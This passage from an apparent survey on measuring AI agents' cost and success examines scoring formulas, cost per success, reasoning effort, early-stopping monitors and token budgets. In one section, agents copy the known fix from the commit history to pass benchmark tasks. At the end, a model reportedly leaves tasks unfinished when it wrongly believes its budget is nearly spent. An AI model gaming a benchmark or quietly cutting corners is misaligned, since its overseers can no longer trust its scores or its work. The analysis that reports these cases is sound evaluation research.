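Both measures also leave out the damage that failures cause. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card, and they point out that web benchmarks score such a run zero, the same as a run in which the agent declines to answer. If each failure causes damage of *h*, the value of a run is *Vp* − *h*(1 − *p*) − *c*, and X is better than Y whenever *V* + *h* is more than $3. If a solved task is worth only $1 to a user, X is still the better choice when a failure costs more than $2 to clean up.

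### Single scores that mix success and effort

Robotics and algorithm research combined success and effort in one score long before language-model agents existed. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommends success weighted by path length (SPL) for robots that have to find their way to a goal. For *N* attempts,

SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *Sᵢ* · *ℓᵢ* / max(*pᵢ*, *ℓᵢ*)

where *Sᵢ* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *ℓᵢ* is the length of the shortest path, and *pᵢ* is the length of the path the robot took. *SmallPlan* (2025) repeats an example from the 2018 paper. A robot that reaches half of its goals by the shortest path scores 0.5, and so does a robot that reaches all of them by paths twice as long as necessary. The formula treats the two as equally good, which few people who had sent a robot to fetch something would accept.

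Penalised average runtime, a measure from research on algorithms, weights failures much more heavily. *ParamILS* (2014) defines it as the mean runtime with every failed run counted as *k* times the time limit. A run stopped at the limit has no known runtime, so the mean can't be calculated without assigning it a value.

With a large *k*, the score depends almost entirely on the failure rate. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) compared three methods on 240 problems with a 300-second limit and found the same ranking for penalty factors of 1, 2 and 10. The best method failed on 27 problems, which account for 62% of its score at a factor of 1 and 94% at a factor of 10. The stable ranking isn't strong evidence that the factor doesn't matter, because the best method already led at a factor of 1 and had the fewest failures, so a higher factor could only increase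 its lead.

#### RideWay

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, adapted SPL to agents that book car rides by talking to a customer and calling software tools. The benchmark has 58 tasks in Chinese, with a language model playing the customer. People first did each task in the agent's place, and their median numbers of messages and tool calls became the reference. A failed run scores zero. A successful run scores

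*U* = 0.8838ᵃ × 0.7829ᵇ

where *a* is the number of tool calls above the reference and *b* the number of messages to the customer above it.

Han and colleagues fitted the two penalties to human judgments. They showed annotators pairs of successful runs at the same task, asked which was more efficient, and used 320 of these votes to set the penalties. The penalty for an extra message came out about twice as large as the penalty for an extra tool call. On new tasks, the score matched 78.7% of people's choices overall and 90.6% where the number of messages differed. Where only the tool calls differed, it did no better than chance, because some extra calls are waste and others are useful checks.

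Of the 24 models tested, the one with the highest success rate (87.4%) came tenth on this score. This is useful, but the size of the penalties is questionable. In one successful run, which scored 0.16, the agent sent seven unnecessary messages and asked for the same address three times after the customer had told it to handle things. Another run scored lower, at 0.11, although the agent booked a ride correctly and sent no unnecessary messages. It made 18 extra tool calls, which the customer would hardly notice unless they caused a delay.

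Annotators only compared successful runs, so their votes also provide no evidence of how much success is worth relative to effort. The formula gives the same score, 0.48, to an agent that books every ride but always sends three unnecessary messages and to one that fails 52% of its customers but is perfectly efficient with the rest. Most customers would surely prefer the first agent.

#### Cost as a separate axis

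*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) argues that evaluators should never blend cost into a quality score. The paper tests a blended score on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests with graded results. Among 95 recent models, the quality score alone ranked the models much as the contest rating does, with a Kendall correlation of 0.94 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). Mixing in cost lowered the correlation to −0.35, because the blended score was ranking models by cost and good models tend to be expensive.

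The order also depended on the exchange rate *λ*, which sets how much better a result must be to justify a higher cost. At *λ* = 1, twice the quality justifies twice the cost. As *λ* went from 0.5 to 2, 129 of 137 pairs of neighbours in the ranking swapped places. Dong and colleagues therefore ask anyone who claims a lead to give the range of *λ* over which it holds. For instance, an agent with twice a rival's quality at four times the cost leads only if *λ* is below 0.5. An agent that leads at every *λ* is at least as good on both quality and cost, so no exchange rate is needed.

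Cost is most informative when pass rates can't separate the agents. Six of the ten best agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 record their tokens, and the pass rates of these six are statistically tied. Their median tokens per run varied by a factor of 7.3. For the four whose runs Dong and colleagues could price, the median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47, and the cheapest agent used the model with the highest price per token. A buyer can choose among the tied agents by cost without a measurable loss in pass rate.

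Single scores are still useful. A program that searches through thousands of agent settings needs one number to optimise, and *ParamILS* used penalised average runtime to tune algorithms. Han and colleagues also tested a rule that compares messages first and uses tool calls only to break ties. The rule predicted people's choices as well as Han and colleagues' formula did, but it gives only an order, which can't be averaged over tasks. A published formula also commits the evaluator to an exchange rate in advance, which prevents them from reporting two columns and stressing whichever looks better after seeing the results.

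The ALE-Bench result is a reason to avoid exchange rates that nobody can justify, more than a reason to avoid single scores. Dong and colleagues compare multiples of quality with multiples of cost, and costs usually vary by much larger multiples, which is probably why cost dominated the score. Value minus cost is also a single score, but its exchange rate is an amount of money that a user can justify. If a solved task is worth $100 and a run costs a dollar or two, cost can decide only between agents with nearly equal pass rates. An evaluator who wants a single score should use this one, state *V*, and report the pass rate and cost beside it.

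### The same measures in each difficulty bin

The invented agent that gives up early on hard tasks shows how these measures differ between bins. Giving up early changes its results and costs only on the hard tasks, which make up 20 of the 400. In the table, a solved task is worth $10. Penalised cost counts each failure as $40, ten times the $4 limit per run, and is calculated as if all runs in a bin cost the same.

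| Measure | Easy | Medium | Hard, before | Hard, after | All, before | All, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 90% | 60% | 30% | 0% | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Cost per run | $0.10 | $0.60 | $4.00 | $2.00 | $0.37 | $0.27 |
| Cost per success | $0.11 | $1.00 | $13.33 | infinite | $0.45 | $0.33 |
| Value minus cost | $8.90 | $5.40 | −$1.00 | −$2.00 | $7.88 | $7.83 |
| Penalised cost | $4.09 | $16.36 | $29.20 | $40.00 | $7.19 | $7.73 |

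Over the whole benchmark, both versions are on the frontier, and the new one looks 26% cheaper per success. In the hard bin, the new version drops off the frontier because it solves nothing, and using no agent would give the same result at no cost. Overall cost per success doesn't show this because it averages the bins' figures weighted by each bin's share of the successes, and most successes are on easy tasks. Penalised cost is the only measure in the table that is clearly better for the old version overall, which is an argument for single scores with a heavy penalty for failure.

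Each extra success from the old version costs an extra $6.67 compared with the new one, both overall and in the hard bin, since the versions differ only there. A user who values a solved task at $10 would therefore prefer the old version to the new one, which wastes $2 on every hard task. But compared with not attempting hard tasks at all, each of the old version's successes on them costs $13.33. The best policy at $10 is to skip the hard tasks, which raises value minus cost to $7.93 per task, and the user can find this policy only from the figures for each bin. If hard tasks are worth $20 each, the old version is worth running on them, but the new version is not worth running on them at any value. To apply this, the user has to recognise hard tasks before paying for a run.

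In Erol and colleagues' results, the most cost-effective model changed with difficulty, so a single figure for easy and hard problems together would describe neither set accurately. On two-digit addition, Llama-3.1-8B cost $0.00005 per correct answer and the reasoning model o1 cost $0.019, about 400 times as much. On the AIME problems, when the expert's price for unsolved problems is included, o1 cost $2.85 and Llama cost $15.33.

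Some single scores are not comparable between bins. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) warns against using SPL to compare parts of a dataset whose shortest paths differ a lot in length. A robot that travels two metres further than necessary scores 0.5 on a two-metre path and 0.91 on a 20-metre one, so it seems to do better on long routes. Penalised runtimes are similarly hard to compare, because their size depends on the problems in the set. *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021) therefore rescales them so that 0 represents choosing the best algorithm for each problem and 1 represents using the single best algorithm for all of them. An evaluator who reports such scores by bin should compare agents within each bin, not scores between bins.

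## Failed runs and the comparison of costs on solved tasks

An agent's cost per run depends partly on how it fails. An agent that gives up early on hard tasks has a lower cost per run than one that keeps running until the scaffold stops it, although neither solves those tasks.

*CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, shows how much these costs can differ. Its agent first decides whether a task is possible. It correctly refused 20 impossible tasks, which together cost less than one average task. It failed to recognise seven other impossible tasks, and each cost 2.8 times as much as an average task. An agent that wrongly refused hard but possible tasks would save just as much money, so its low cost per run would be misleading.

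Long failures seem to be more common than short ones. In *CURA*, the median failed run took 23 steps and the median successful run took 10. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared seven scaffolds and five models on one software task. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, and the median completed run used 81,510. In *Beyond Accuracy*, failed repairs cost between 1.3 and 5.4 times as much as successful ones, depending on the agent.

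These ratios don't show that failing itself makes a run longer. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) explains that an agent's failures come from harder tasks than its successes do, and that when different agents are compared on one task, the failures come from the weaker agents. Only comparing repeated runs by the same agent on the same task avoids both problems.

The evaluator also affects the cost of a failed run by setting the token limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed 10 million tokens per run on Terminal-Bench and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, and an agent that doesn't stop on its own will use the whole limit. When nearly every run fails, as with the small models that Tripathy and colleagues tested, the mean cost per run is close to the mean cost of a failed run.

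### Averaging only over solved tasks

Some researchers leave failed runs out of the average cost. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* calculates costs only over completed runs and reports the completion rate and the cost of failure separately. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) measures wasted effort only in successful runs, on the grounds that a failed run is not efficient even if it uses few resources. This works well for a single task, but over a whole benchmark each agent's average covers a different set of tasks. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) warns of survivorship bias for this reason.

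In the following invented example, the bias reverses the ranking.

| | Easy tasks solved | Cost of each | Hard tasks solved | Cost of each | Average per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50 | $1.00 | 2 | $6.00 | $1.19 |
| Agent B | 50 | $0.80 | 20 | $5.00 | $2.00 |

B costs less than A on both easy and hard tasks, but its average cost per solved task is 68% higher because hard tasks make up 29% of the tasks it solves and only 4% of those A solves. If B stopped solving 18 of its hard tasks, its average would fall from $2.00 to $0.96. An agent can therefore lower this average by solving fewer hard tasks.

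Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It can't happen to pass rates when both agents run every task, because each bin then has the same weight for both agents. It can happen to average cost over solved tasks, where each bin's weight depends on how many of its tasks the agent solved.

Counting the cost of failed runs doesn't necessarily correct the ranking. Suppose the benchmark consists of these 50 easy and 20 hard tasks, and A gives up on the other 18 hard ones after spending $1 on each. A spends $80 in total, or $1.54 per success, which is still less than B's $2.00. But on the hard tasks, A spends $30 and solves two, at $15 per success, while B spends $5 per success. B is cheaper per success in both bins but more expensive per success overall. A would have to spend more than $2.33 on each failure for B to be cheaper per success overall.

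The example only works if hard tasks cost much more than easy ones even when an agent solves them. The cost of a run does depend heavily on the task. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) had agents solve the same problems in several programming languages, and differences between problems explained 73% to 97% of the variation in output tokens, depending on the model. Average cost is therefore very sensitive to which tasks it includes.

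### Tasks that every agent solves

The standard remedy is to compare costs only on the tasks that all the agents solve. In the example, there are 52 such tasks, on which A averages $1.19 and B averages $0.96. The comparison shows that B does the same work for 19% less, but it leaves out 18 of the 20 hard tasks, which are the main reason to choose B.

A common set shrinks as more agents join the comparison. On *GameEngineBench* (2026), eleven configurations together solved 67 of 110 programming tasks, but 16 of those were each solved by only one configuration. A common set would exclude those 16 and every other task that any of the eleven failed. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 77 tasks that can take hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 37, but no task was solved by more than 13 of the 15 models, so the common set is empty.

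Comparing agents two at a time keeps more tasks, but each pair is compared on a different set of tasks. A regression can use more of the data. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* gives each problem its own baseline cost and estimates how much each language adds to it. The same method would work for agents and could include any task that at least two of them solved. Its simplest form assumes that one agent's cost advantage over another is the same on easy and hard tasks, which is often the point in dispute.

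Evaluators can also compare the cost of solved tasks within each difficulty bin. This removes most of the reversal but leaves some bias, because the two hard tasks that A solved are probably among the easiest of the 20.

When agents attempt each task several times, a cost comparison on the tasks they both solve can include all runs or only the passing ones. Suppose two agents each spend $1 per run on a task, but one passes every time and the other passes one time in five. The average cost of a passing run is $1 for both. Dividing the cost of all runs by the number of passes gives $1 per success for the first agent and $5 for the second.

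### Reasoning effort

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before they act. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used common sets to measure the cost of higher settings. They ran eight models at up to five settings each on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and a sample of 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Each common set contains the tasks that one model solved at every setting, so the costs are compared between settings of the same model.

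On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's mean cost on these tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh, the highest setting tested for that model. The average number of model calls roughly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4. Because each call processes the conversation again, input cost rose from $0.17 to $0.60, and output accounts for the rest of the increase. This comparison can't show any extra successes from the higher setting, because the common set leaves out every task that only that setting solved.

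Switching reasoning off doesn't reliably save money. On the tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, running without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much as low effort, because the model made 21.5 calls on average instead of 5.4. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap for Google's open model Gemma 4 on data-analysis tasks, where it took 18.0 turns on average with reasoning and 108.8 without. Without reasoning, it tried to edit files 2,757 times and failed 95.4% of the time, often repeating the same mistake.

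#### Lost tasks and repeated runs

Higher effort usually raised the number of tasks solved, but not always. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh, losing eight tasks and gaining five. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting, and chance could easily produce this result. If each of the 13 changed tasks was equally likely to be gained or lost, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time.

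The findings were checked against published results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks with four runs per setting. A task counted as solved if any of the four runs passed. Even so, at every step up in effort, each of the five models failed at least one task it had solved at the lower setting. When effort rose from high to xhigh, Claude Sonnet 5 solved seven more tasks but failed 12 that it had solved at high.

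Four runs are still too few to rule out chance, and Sun and colleagues found that tasks were lost at rates comparable to chance. The study therefore doesn't establish that more reasoning makes a model worse at any particular task. Its cost result is much firmer. On DeepSWE, mean cost on the common set rose with every step up in effort for all five models, and GPT-5.6-sol cost 4.16 times as much at xhigh as at low. The largest increase, 13.58 times for GPT-5.6-luna, is less reliable because it comes from only four tasks.

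#### Leaked fixes

Another problem with the SWE-Bench Pro figures is that models can copy the human fix from the project's commit history. GPT-5.6-sol opened the commit with the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. Some of the money spent on higher effort therefore paid for finding the existing fix.

Sun and colleagues removed the history, restricted network access and ran the same tasks again. In the original environment, GPT-5.6-sol's pass rate had risen from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at xhigh. In the corrected one, it was 59.1% at both settings. With 44 tasks, a real gain of several points could go unnoticed, but copying may explain all of the original improvement. At their highest setting, all eight models had pass rates 11 to 30 percentage points lower in the corrected environment.

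The increase in cost remained after the correction. The new common sets had 10 to 20 tasks per model, and on these tasks each model's highest setting cost 1.8 to 26 times as much as its lowest setting with reasoning.

#### More effort only after a failure

If extra effort is wasted on tasks that low effort solves, a user could start with low effort and pay for more only when necessary. Sun and colleagues used their recorded runs to estimate the effect of starting at the lowest reasoning setting and retrying at the highest when the benchmark's check finds a failure. Compared with always using xhigh, this policy would raise GPT-5.6-sol's pass rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%. However, four of the eight models would cost more, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose cost would rise by 88%.

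The policy matched or beat the highest setting for every model on every benchmark, but this was almost guaranteed because it gets a second attempt and a success on either attempt counts. A fairer test gives every policy a retry after a failure. These are the DeepSWE results for GPT-5.6-sol.

| First attempt, then retry | Pass rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 59.6% | $1.69 |
| Low, xhigh | 76.8% | $3.80 |
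| Xhigh, xhigh | 79.9% | $6.04 |

Raising the effort for the retry costs about $12 for each extra success, compared with staying at low. Using xhigh from the start costs $73 for each extra success, compared with escalating. Among these three policies, starting low and escalating is best if a solved task is worth between $12 and $73. All three depend on a reliable check after the first attempt, which many users lack.

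### Ending likely failures early

Another way to spend less on failures is to predict them. *AgentStop* measured the potential savings by running Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a small open model, on a laptop. The agent failed 406 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A failed run used 3.0 watt-hours on average and a successful one 1.5, so failed runs used 90% of the energy.

The stopping rule checks each run once, after a fixed step such as the fifth. It uses three signals from the steps so far:

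- the ten lowest probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote in each step, which indicate how unsure it was
- the number of output tokens in each step
- the amount of text that each step repeats from the one before

A set of small decision trees, trained on completed runs by the same agent, predicts the chance of success from these signals. If the chance is below a threshold, the run ends. The prediction uses almost no energy because the model has already produced the signals.

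Checking at step five cut wasted energy by up to 18–19% and lost fewer than 5% of the 94 successes, or at most four tasks. Wasted energy means the energy used by failed runs, including runs the rule stopped that would otherwise have succeeded. The saving in total energy is slightly smaller, since successful runs use energy too.

These savings are simulated from complete runs. The calculation leaves out everything after step 60, because no run succeeded beyond that point. A 60-step limit would save the energy used after that step without any prediction, although nobody could have known the right limit before seeing the results.

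A stronger agent fails less often, so there are fewer failed runs to cut short and more successful runs that could be stopped by mistake. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, adapted the rule to check at every step and tested it on Qwen3.6-27B, which solves about two-thirds of the tasks in the same benchmark. With a target of losing 5% of successes, the adapted rule saved 12.5% of the tokens. A rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%. Their own monitor, a small language model that reads the agent's recent steps, saved 20.4%.

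#### Do the losses fall on long tasks?

*AgentStop* doesn't break down the lost successes by task length, but there are reasons to suspect that long tasks are affected most. A rule based on step count stops only the longest runs, so every success it loses is a long one. The adapted version of AgentStop saved barely more than that rule, which suggests that it stopped many of the same runs. AgentStop also uses output length as a signal, partly because length may reflect task difficulty.

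The most direct evidence comes from a different monitor. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to predict failure from an agent's last three steps and checked each run every three steps. With the same threshold and the same agent, the monitor wrongly stopped 1.0% of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified and 27.8% on SWE-Bench Pro. Successful runs are somewhat longer on SWE-Bench Pro, with a median of 16 steps instead of 13, which gives the monitor more chances to stop them by mistake. Liang and colleagues consider length a plausible contributor to the gap, alongside differences in how the monitor scored the runs.

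An overall limit on lost successes doesn't protect hard tasks. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) lets users choose the minimum share of successes to keep. On TextCraft, a set of crafting tasks in a text-based game, raising that share from 90% to 95% reduced the saving in output tokens from 60.2% to 45.0%. The invented agent in the earlier example of giving up early passed 330 tasks, only six of them hard. A rule that may lose 5% of those passes could lose 16, including all six hard ones.

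#### When stopping pays

Liang and colleagues derive a simple condition for early stopping to lower the cost per success. Let *g* be the share of the running cost that stopping saves, *m* the cost of the monitor as a share of the original running cost, and *r* the share of successes lost. Spending falls to 1 − *g* + *m* of its former level and successes to 1 − *r*, so

new cost per success / old cost per success = (1 − *g* + *m*)/(1 − *r*).

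This is below 1 only if *g* > *m* + *r*. The cost of an expensive monitor alone can break this condition. Monitoring 425 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol cost $33.20, while the runs themselves cost $28.44 in total.

A user can be worse off even when the condition is met. On SWE-Bench Pro, the monitor that stopped 27.8% of the runs that would have succeeded cut cost per success by 24%. The number of solved tasks fell from 144 to 104 out of 213, and total spending fell by about 45%. The monitor therefore saved about 1.6 times the original average cost per success for each success it lost. A user who values a solved task at more than that would have been better off letting the runs finish.

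### Choosing a cost figure

The right cost figure depends on what the reader wants to know. In the table, which uses agents A and B from the reversal example, A gives up on 18 hard tasks after spending $1 on each.

| Question | Cost figure | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will one run at every task cost on average? | Cost per run, failures included | $1.14 | $2.00 |
| How much spending does each solved task require? | Cost per success | $1.54 | $2.00 |
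| How much does it require on hard tasks? | Cost per success in the hard bin | $15.00 | $5.00 |
| Which agent does the same work for less? | Mean cost on the common set | $1.19 | $0.96 |
| What does the agent spend when it fails? | Cost per failed run | $1.00 | no failures |

A buyer choosing between the two also needs to know the extra cost per extra success. B costs $60 more in total and solves 18 more tasks, which is $3.33 per additional task solved. The buyer can't answer any of these questions for both agents from the average cost over each agent's own solved tasks, which is $1.19 for A and $2.00 for B.

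A figure for the common set should appear with the set's size and difficulty. Here the set contains 52 of the 70 tasks, and only two of the 52 are hard.

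## Success as a function of the budget allowed

An agent's pass rate depends on its token budget, the number of tokens a run may use before the scaffold stops it. A run that reaches the limit counts as a failure, even if the agent would have solved the task two turns later. Raising the limit can therefore raise the pass rate without any change in the agent. The easiest way to make an agent cheaper to run is to lower the limit.

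Runs that hit a limit can make up most of an agent's failures. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), the model Nemotron-3-Ultra failed 71 of 540 attempts at a set of problems, and 59 of those failures ended at a step or token limit. But hitting a limit doesn't prove that the limit caused the failure. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an international testing exercise in which one model used up its tokens in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Doubling its limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely changed its success rate.

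*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) reports a similar result. Its agents had to turn a language model's skill at a task into a cheap program. Repeating the over-budget runs without a limit helped some agents substantially, but 47 of the 60 results were still clearly worse than the language model's own, down from 48.

Statisticians call an observation censored if it ends before the outcome is known. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats runs that reach a limit fixed in advance as censored, but counts malformed output as a sign that the agent was struggling. An ordinary pass rate counts both as failures, so evaluators should also report how many runs ended at the limit.

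### The cumulative success curve

A cumulative success curve gives the share of runs that have passed by the time they have used *t* tokens:

*S*(*t*) = (runs that pass within *t* tokens) / (all runs)

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent five times with a limit of 10 million tokens.

| Run | How it ends | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passes | 1 million |
| 2 | Passes | 1.5 million |
| 3 | Passes | 6 million |
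| 4 | Submits a wrong solution | 2 million |
| 5 | Reaches the limit | 10 million |

The pass rate is zero for limits below 1 million tokens and 20% at 1 million. It rises to 40% at 1.5 million and 60% at 6 million, then stays flat. Run 4 fails at any limit. Run 5 might have passed at 11 million tokens, or it might never have passed, so the pass rate at a limit of 20 million could be 60% or 80%.

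The same five runs also show how many tokens the agent would have used under each lower limit, because each run would have used either its full number of tokens or the limit, whichever is smaller.

| Limit | Pass rate | Tokens per run | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 0% | 0.5 million | infinite |
| 1 million | 20% | 1.0 million | 5.0 million |
| 1.5 million | 40% | 1.4 million | 3.5 million |
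| 6 million | 60% | 3.3 million | 5.5 million |
| 10 million | 60% | 4.1 million | 6.8 million |

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular found the same dip in cost per success on difficult hacking tasks. The cost is high at first because hardly any runs pass, and it later rises again because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The token limit with the lowest cost per success is not always the best choice. In the example, raising the limit from 1.5 million to 6 million tokens yields one more success for 9.5 million more tokens, which may well be worth the money.

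### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

AISI researchers drew these curves for 12 models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five of the benchmarks. For the other two, they reused earlier results from ten models on 71 hacking challenges and five models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Each model made five runs per task in each condition.

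Besides raising the limits, the researchers made two changes so that models could use the extra tokens. When a conversation exceeded 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier turns with a summary. Agents could also submit up to 999 solutions per run. In one condition, the scaffold reported whether each submission was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. In the other, it only confirmed that the answer had been saved. A second language model ended the run if the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer.

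The table shows the average gain in score, and its spread, when the budget rises from the typical published limit to AISI's limit. Where published limits vary, the gain is measured from the highest one.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical limit (tokens) | AISI's limit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
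| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| Hacking challenges | 71 | – | 50 million | – |
| The Last Ones | 1 | – | 100 million | – |

The two large gains have spreads nearly as large as the gains themselves, so the average doesn't reliably predict how much any single model will gain. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 problems, and 11.7 points is equivalent to 1.4 of them.

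Published limits matter more on Terminal-Bench than the small gain suggests. The benchmark limited time rather than tokens, and the gain was measured from 7.3 million tokens, roughly what a model uses in 3.3 hours, the longest time allowed for any task. The median task allowed 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from 1 million tokens and reports a gain of about 25% on the two programming benchmarks by 10 million. Most older Terminal-Bench scores probably came from runs that used closer to 1 million tokens. Version 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, which largely removes the problem.

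A higher token limit could hardly have helped on SWE-Bench Pro, because without feedback, 92% of runs ended when the agent was repeating its answer and 8% when it ran out of tokens. The models may also have been near the highest achievable pass rate, since they passed 67% of runs on average at the full budget and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

The researchers also found that every curve was still rising at the budget limit, which was 10 million tokens for the six models on Terminal-Bench and 50 million for the ten on the hacking challenges. But they counted a curve as rising if the last doubling of the budget added as little as about 0.3 percentage points, which on Terminal-Bench meant three more passes in a model's 860 runs.

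#### More submissions and more runs

Letting agents resubmit raised scores on all five benchmarks, from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 14 points, far more than the extra tokens did. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it.

A run passes in this study if any of its submissions is correct, even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one, so a cumulative curve can never fall. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, pass rates fell on most benchmarks. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, and they fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. On most benchmarks, the published curves therefore overstate the pass rate for a user who receives only the agent's final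 answer.

The same token budget can also be split across ten short runs instead of being used for one long run. When a task counted as solved if at least one of the ten runs succeeded, splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 66% to 72% on Terminal-Bench. On Terminal-Bench it helped only once the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens, because with smaller budgets the runs ended before the agent had made meaningful progress. Newer models generally gained less from the split.

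### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can have a higher curve because it solves tasks that older ones could not, needs fewer tokens, or fails less often on tasks it can solve. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measures these three improvements separately. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs on those tasks, and reliability is its pass rate across all runs on those tasks.

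The researchers estimated how each one changed with a model's release date and with task difficulty, which they measured by the median solve rate across models. Their estimates imply the following differences between the oldest and the newest model on tasks of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach | Output tokens | Reliability | Reach grew more on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | no clear change | +61 points | yes |
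| Hacking challenges | +49 points | −75% | +22 points | yes |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 points | −33% | +15 points | yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | no clear change | +22 points | no |
| HealthBench | +10 points | −49% | no clear change | no |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | −19% | +10 points | no clear difference |

On Terminal-Bench, the estimated gain in reach is about 36 points for a task with a solve rate 30 points below average, and 13 points for one 30 points above. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, since older models already solved most of the easy tasks. Reliability also improved mostly on harder tasks in the hacking challenges and on FrontierMath. Terminal-Bench shows the same pattern for reliability, but the difference there could be due to chance. On HealthBench, reliability improved only a little, and the improvement was on easier tasks.

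Comparing token use on solved tasks can mislead because newer models solve harder tasks. Restricting the analysis to tasks that every model solved increased the saving from 33% to 39% on Terminal-Bench (50 of 86 tasks) and reduced it from 75% to 60% on the hacking challenges (27 of 71). Newer models do save tokens, but on most benchmarks their main improvement was that they solved more tasks and solved them more consistently.

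### Budgets missing from published results

Readers often can't tell which point on a curve a published score represents. The AISI researchers collected 61 descriptions of how developers, leaderboards and papers had run these benchmarks.

| Detail | Descriptions that omit it |
|---|---|
| Limit on turns | 57 (93%) |
| Limit on money | 57 (93%) |
| Limit on time | 47 (77%) |
| Limit on tokens | 42 (69%) |
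| Number of runs per task | 34 (56%) |
| Number of submissions per run | 28 (46%) |

Some of these omissions are harmless, because an evaluation with a time limit may have no token limit to report. But several developers announced SWE-Bench Pro scores without giving any of the six details. Such a score could come from 50 turns or from 250, which on this benchmark means roughly half a million tokens or 16 million.

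### Fixed spending and fixed score

In a July 2026 note, METR describes two ways to compare agents using their curves of score against spending. The first, which most benchmarks use, is to compare scores at a fixed level of spending. The second is to compare the spending each agent needs to reach a fixed score, which suits questions about how fast a given ability is getting cheaper.

Ranking agents by their score at a fixed budget can give a different order from ranking them by the budget they need to reach a target score. Suppose X passes 50% of tasks with 1 million tokens and never exceeds 55%, while Y passes 40% with 1 million, 50% with 2 million and 70% with 10 million. X scores higher at 1 million tokens and Y at 10 million. X reaches 50% with half the tokens Y needs, but only Y reaches 60%.

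The token saving at one score describes the whole improvement only if each new model needs the same fraction of its predecessor's tokens, such as a third, at every score. METR doubts that progress looks like this, partly because AISI found that older models could not reach some scores at any budget it tested. For those scores, there is no older token count to compare with the new one. A fixed target score also gives little information about hard tasks unless the evaluator sets one for each difficulty bin, because an agent can pass half of a benchmark on easy tasks alone.

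METR describes a third option, which is to raise spending until the score levels off and report that score. This is close to setting a very large fixed budget, and it fails if the score never levels off.

### Agents that know their budget

Long runs give the right pass rate for a lower limit only if the agent would have behaved the same way under that limit. METR points out that this holds if each step depends only on what has happened so far and not on what the agent expects. Someone with a week to solve a problem may spend the first day reading, but someone with only a day would start writing at once. Epoch AI's scaffold shows the model after every turn how many tokens it has left, so cutting its runs at half the limit would not reproduce runs that had half the limit from the start.

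Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it believed its context window was nearly full. According to Fortune (2025), the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. Cognition restored its normal behaviour by enabling a window of 1 million tokens but capping use at 200,000. The model therefore behaved differently under the same real limit because the apparent limit had changed.

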